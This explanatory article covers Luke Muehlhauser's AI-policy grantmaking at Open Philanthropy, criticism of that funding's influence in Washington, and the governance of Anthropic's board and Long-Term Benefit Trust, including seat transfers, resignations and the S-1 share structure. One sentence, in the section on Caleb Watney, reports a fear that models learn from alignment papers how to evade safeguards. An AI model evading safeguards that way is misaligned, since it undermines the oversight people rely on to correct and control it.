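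Several other ideas had yet to be fully carried out in July 2026, when Caleb Watney, Coefficient Giving's new head of public policy, set out his plans in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. He wrote that uncertainty about antitrust law could still stop AI companies from cooperating on safety. He called for an impartial body to investigate AI accidents and for a healthy range of outside auditors. He also wanted about $84 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models, so that it could do the work the Trump administration had already assigned to it.

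### Too much influence in Washington?

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for *Fortune* in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators helping Senate leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Another fellow had come to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on distant dangers rather than on rules that would restrain technology companies now.

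Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, was also critical. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, who by then ran RAND, he argued that RAND had helped write Biden's order and that the order would protect established AI companies and restrict speech. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks. Open Philanthropy also supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI staff in government and had Matheny on its board.

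Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so Cruz was wrong when he called it in his letter "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, though, which gave some basis to the worry about conflicts of interest.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. According to documents the newspaper obtained, Georgetown kept Buchanan on its payroll but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, which complicates the story of donors paying for officials.

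Open Philanthropy's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, gave a broader defence in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025). They wrote that they supported experts who disagreed with them and with each other. For example, they had funded the groups behind two studies that pointed in opposite directions on whether language models make biological attacks easier. They also said they wanted work on AI safety to stay bipartisan and were often sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms.

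That answers the charge that the money bought a single opinion, but not the charge that a funder can decide which questions Washington spends its time on, since both studies were about the kind of catastrophe that Open Philanthropy most wanted people to study. The critics were right that Muehlhauser sought influence, but this was hardly secret, since he had said publicly in 2020 that he was funding training and advice for governments. They disagreed about the effect of that influence. Some expected it to lead to too few rules for AI companies, while Cruz expected too many.

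### Too little advocacy?

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, made nearly the opposite complaint in 2025. He argued that most research on AI governance was too academic and abstract to change much. He wrote that good ideas don't spread through politics by themselves, and that the field had at least three researchers for every advocate. In his view, many proposals were "orphaned" because nobody was taking them to people who could act on them. He wanted funders to move money and jobs from research to advocacy, though he doubted that many would.

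The ratio alone doesn't prove Green-Lowe's case, because one advocate may be able to promote the work of several researchers. Muehlhauser's caution also made sense while he couldn't tell good goals from bad ones, since successful advocacy for a bad goal is worse than none. That defence weakened once he had twelve goals he favoured. He still thought none of them was ready to become law, which is a reason to fund detailed drafting before advocacy. Green-Lowe thought plenty of ideas were already waiting for someone to promote them.

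Responding to misconceptions about their grants in general, Open Philanthropy staff wrote that they had limited money, staff and knowledge, and that some useful activities were impossible for them or better left to others. They also wrote that people couldn't tell from a rejection alone why it was made. Open Philanthropy did fund some work of the kind Green-Lowe wanted, recommending $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, which promotes AI issues as well as doing policy research. The attacks from Washington suggest that more open lobbying would have given critics more to object to.

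### A new division of the work

In July 2026 Muehlhauser handed over most of his US work. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would oversee US AI policy, along with government relations and a fund for economic growth and scientific progress. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy supported early on. Muehlhauser had helped recruit him to take over the US portfolio. Muehlhauser renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy". The team may still make some US grants, but Coefficient Giving hopes that Watney will eventually take over all of them.

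Watney shares Muehlhauser's old doubt about choosing goals too early. As an example, he said that safety researchers a few years ago wanted AI models to be trained on alignment papers, but many now fear that models learn from them how to evade safeguards. Watney therefore wants to build institutions that can change course and have well-tested proposals ready for when a crisis makes new laws possible.

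In 2023 Muehlhauser wrote that he knew much less about politics in other countries than about US politics. He thought the world needed global regulation of AI, but he had not yet seen a proposal he expected to be both feasible and effective. His best guess was that the United States should adopt a good policy first and persuade other countries to follow.

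## Joining and leaving Anthropic's board

Muehlhauser was a director of Anthropic in April 2023, when he published his ideas for US policy, which would have affected Anthropic and other companies. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. The board chooses and oversees the company's leaders.

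It isn't publicly clear when Muehlhauser joined the board or which shareholders elected him. He must have joined between the founding and April 2023. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can now elect most of the directors, can't have chosen him, because Anthropic gave it that power only when the third funding round closed in May 2023. Investors in the second round probably didn't choose him either. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, said in TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024) that second-round stock, much of which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought, carried no votes. The first-round investors and the holders of common stock, including the founders, are therefore the most likely to have elected him.

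Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, had a "weak impression" that Open Philanthropy had the right to fill the seat, but gave no source.

### Ties between the funder and the company

Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led it. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, also invested, so he owned part of the company that Muehlhauser helped to oversee.

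Open Philanthropy and Anthropic were also connected by marriage. Holden Karnofsky, who had once advised donors not to support MIRI and later helped lead Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei. He left Open Philanthropy's staff in 2024 but stayed on its board. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he explained that he no longer did much grantmaking and thought the organisation would benefit from "less ambiguity about my role in its funding decisions", especially given his marriage. A reader replied that the conflict of interest was more worrying if he was going to influence national policy, since he could lose a lot of money if governments paused AI development. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to give up all her shares, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights.

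Some of the ties are older than the company. Dario Amodei and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano shared a house with Karnofsky while they were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

None of this shows how Muehlhauser got his seat. Few people worked on the risks of advanced AI in the 2010s, and many of them knew each other, so founders who wanted a director with that background had few candidates. But an outsider had good reason to wonder how independent the funder and the company were of each other.

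### How seats pass to the trust

Stockholders in an ordinary company elect the directors and can remove or sue them. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that these powers push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. It thought this arrangement was a poor fit for AI, which could greatly harm or benefit people who have no dealings with the company.

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. That makes it harder for stockholders to sue a board that puts safety first. But Israel told TIME that the arrangement was "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that neglected the company's public purpose.

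The trust is supposed to add some accountability. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and trustees elect their own successors. The trust owns a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but gives it the right to elect and remove some directors. Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain major steps. Directors elected by the trust still have the usual legal duties to stockholders, so they can't act solely in the public's interest.

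Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) described the trust's design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They had advised the company on it as outside lawyers. The trust gains its power in steps. Anthropic said it chose this approach because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure and thought a young company works best when few parties have a say. The first-round investment documents of 2021 had already provided for a similar committee, which would elect its first director in 2023.

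In May 2024 the trust could elect one of the five directors. It would gain a second seat in July and a third in November. Stein-Perlman found the rule behind the November date when he obtained the company's founding document from the state of Delaware, which he discussed in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The last step comes on the earlier of two dates:

- eight months after the board finds that Anthropic has raised $6 billion
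- 24 May 2027

The board would have made its finding in about March 2024, eight months before November. That fits the company's fundraising, because Amazon invested another $2.75 billion that month, bringing its total investment to $4 billion. If Anthropic had raised money more slowly, the trust could have waited another two and a half years, until 2027, for its third seat. That date is four years after the third funding round, in line with Anthropic's promise that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

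Stein-Perlman worked out which seats would change hands:

| Director in May 2024 | Who would fill the seat |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi, of the investment firm Spark Capital | Stockholders |
| Jay Kreps | The trust, from the start |
| Luke Muehlhauser | The trust, from July 2024 |
| Daniela Amodei | The trust, from November 2024 |

Stockholders could still change these rules without the trustees' consent. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman had worried that this might be easy, but the certificate partly reassured him. Until November 2025, a change needed either 75% of all stockholder votes or separate majorities of the founders' shares, the first-round shares and the other voting preferred shares. After that, the threshold for all stockholder votes rose to 85%, and the thresholds for the founders' shares and the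 other voting preferred shares rose to 75%.

At least 75% of the directors also had to agree. On a board of five that meant four, so once the trust had elected three directors, the other two could not change the certificate alone. Amazon and Google had no votes, according to Israel. But the trust agreement, the contract that governs the trustees, was not public, and Stein-Perlman thought it might contain other ways for stockholders to weaken the trust.

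### The resignation

On 29 May 2024 Anthropic announced that the trust had elected its first director, Jay Kreps, the co-founder and chief executive of the data company Confluent. Anthropic added that, "separately", Muehlhauser had decided to leave the board "to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy". Daniela Amodei thanked him for his guidance during the company's "first phase of growth".

Kreps took the board's fifth seat, which the trust had been due to fill since 2023, and Muehlhauser's seat was left empty. Some readers thought Kreps had replaced Muehlhauser because the board had four members both before and after the announcement. Stein-Perlman had been asking why the trust was so late in electing anyone, but he believed Anthropic's claim that Muehlhauser's departure was unrelated to Kreps's arrival.

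Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gives a fuller, second-hand explanation. He reports that Muehlhauser said he had resigned because the board seat conflicted with his work at Open Philanthropy and its policy advocacy. This is compatible with Anthropic's wording, but "focus" suggests that he was short of time, and a conflict would have been a problem however much time he had.

Mowshowitz didn't accept that there was a conflict. He wrote that if a director of Anthropic couldn't also argue for strong regulation, something might be very wrong at Anthropic. He has a point, since the company presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. But the difficulty would remain even if Anthropic supported regulation. Muehlhauser had a legal duty to the company as a director, and as a grantmaker he could pay people to promote licences and audits for its whole industry. Critics could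 question his motives whether such rules cost Anthropic money or protected it from smaller rivals that couldn't afford to comply.

One of Mowshowitz's readers thought Muehlhauser could have managed the conflict. The reader wrote that Open Philanthropy funded very little direct policy work, and that Anthropic supported most of what it did fund, such as better ways to test models and more money for the federal standards agency. The reader also saw no sign that Open Philanthropy was about to change its approach. This makes it less likely that Muehlhauser's duties to the two organizations would have clashed, but it makes the conflict of interest look worse, because a director of Anthropic was helping to fund policies that Anthropic wanted. Four months later, Senator Ted Cruz claimed that Open Philanthropy was the AI companies' charitable arm. That claim would have been harder to rebut if the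 head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking had still been on Anthropic's board.

A director often handles a conflict of interest by staying out of the decisions it affects. That would have been awkward for Muehlhauser, because his other job was mainly about laws on advanced AI, and almost any such law would affect Anthropic.

### Did he give up the more important job?

Mowshowitz also thought Muehlhauser had probably chosen the wrong role. He acknowledged that most directors work very part-time, but he considered Anthropic's board the more important assignment. The reader who thought the conflict manageable agreed. This reader was unimpressed by the output of Open Philanthropy's governance team, and argued that even if the team was doing fairly well, Open Philanthropy could easily have found someone with similar beliefs to run it.

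Six months earlier, in November 2023, OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the decision last. After five days of pressure from staff and investors, he returned, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Muehlhauser would have been in a weaker position than those directors, with one vote out of five and a legal duty to stockholders that they did not have.

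Stein-Perlman replied to the critics that the trust would control Muehlhauser's seat from July, so he was giving up only a month or two that he could count on. This makes his resignation much less of a loss, and it may explain why nobody rushed to fill the seat before the trust took over. But the trust could have kept him on, an option his resignation removed. As a sitting director who knew both the company and the risks, he would have been an obvious candidate.

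Stein-Perlman wished that someone focused on safety had taken the seat, and he thought Open Philanthropy had probably made a mistake in giving up the right to fill it, if it had that right. He also worried about the trust. Two of its first five members had a background in AI safety: Christiano and Jason Matheny, CSET's former director. Matheny, by then head of RAND, had left the trust in December 2023 because of a possible conflict of interest, or the appearance of one. Christiano left in April 2024, before taking a job at the US government's new AI Safety Institute. By the end of May the trust had not replaced either of them.

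So within six months Anthropic lost three overseers who specialised in AI risk, all of whom also worked on policy or were about to. Their expertise was useful to governments and funders as well as to Anthropic, and it was hard to serve both. This supports Muehlhauser's reason for leaving, but it also strengthens the complaint about his successor, because if people with policy jobs couldn't stay, the trust needed to find safety specialists who didn't have such jobs.

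### Who joined the board afterwards

The trust took almost a year to fill the vacancy. It named Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, on 28 May 2025, according to Particle News' *Reed Hastings Joins Anthropic Board to Advance Safe AI Development*. Muehlhauser's seat was the only empty one of the five, so Hastings in effect succeeded him. Hastings had served on the boards of Microsoft and Facebook, but AI safety was not his field.

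The board then grew to seven. Chris Liddell joined on 13 February 2026, but Anthropic's announcement did not make clear who had elected him. Vas Narasimhan, who had overseen the development of more than 35 medicines, joined on 14 April. Anthropic announced that with his arrival, directors appointed by the trust were "a majority of the Board".

The trust's majority on the seven-member board required four directors. It had appointed Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, so the fourth was either Liddell or Daniela Amodei, whose seat had been due to pass to the trust in November 2024. It can't have been both, because the trust would then have had four of the six directors before Narasimhan arrived. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first assumed that it was Liddell, but Stein-Perlman persuaded him that Amodei was more likely. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) concluded that it was Liddell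 after Anthropic amended its certificate that September. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by loops, lists both Amodeis as directors elected by common stockholders and Liddell as the trust's choice.

If loops is right and the same was true in April, the trust's directors did not become a majority until 17 months after the trust gained the right to one. They lost that majority five weeks later, when Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026. His seat was still empty in early October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Loops pointed out that the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. An empty trust seat therefore gives Dario Amodei the deciding vote when the board splits evenly.

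Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public kept the trust's right to elect most of the board. For the remaining seats, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share with 50.1% of the votes, owned by a company that the seven founders control. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that public stockholders split the other 49.9%. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public stockholders' votes. The founders' share disappears if the number of founders in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, but Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

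By then the only original trustee left was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, named the other three as Stubbs, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The fifth seat was vacant because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had held it, had gone to work for Anthropic. Mowshowitz called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Kingston had made a similar criticism before Stubbs joined. He thought the trustees were well placed to judge foreign policy and economic disruption but less well placed to judge the danger of losing control of AI, although Bernanke had endorsed a book on that danger by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.
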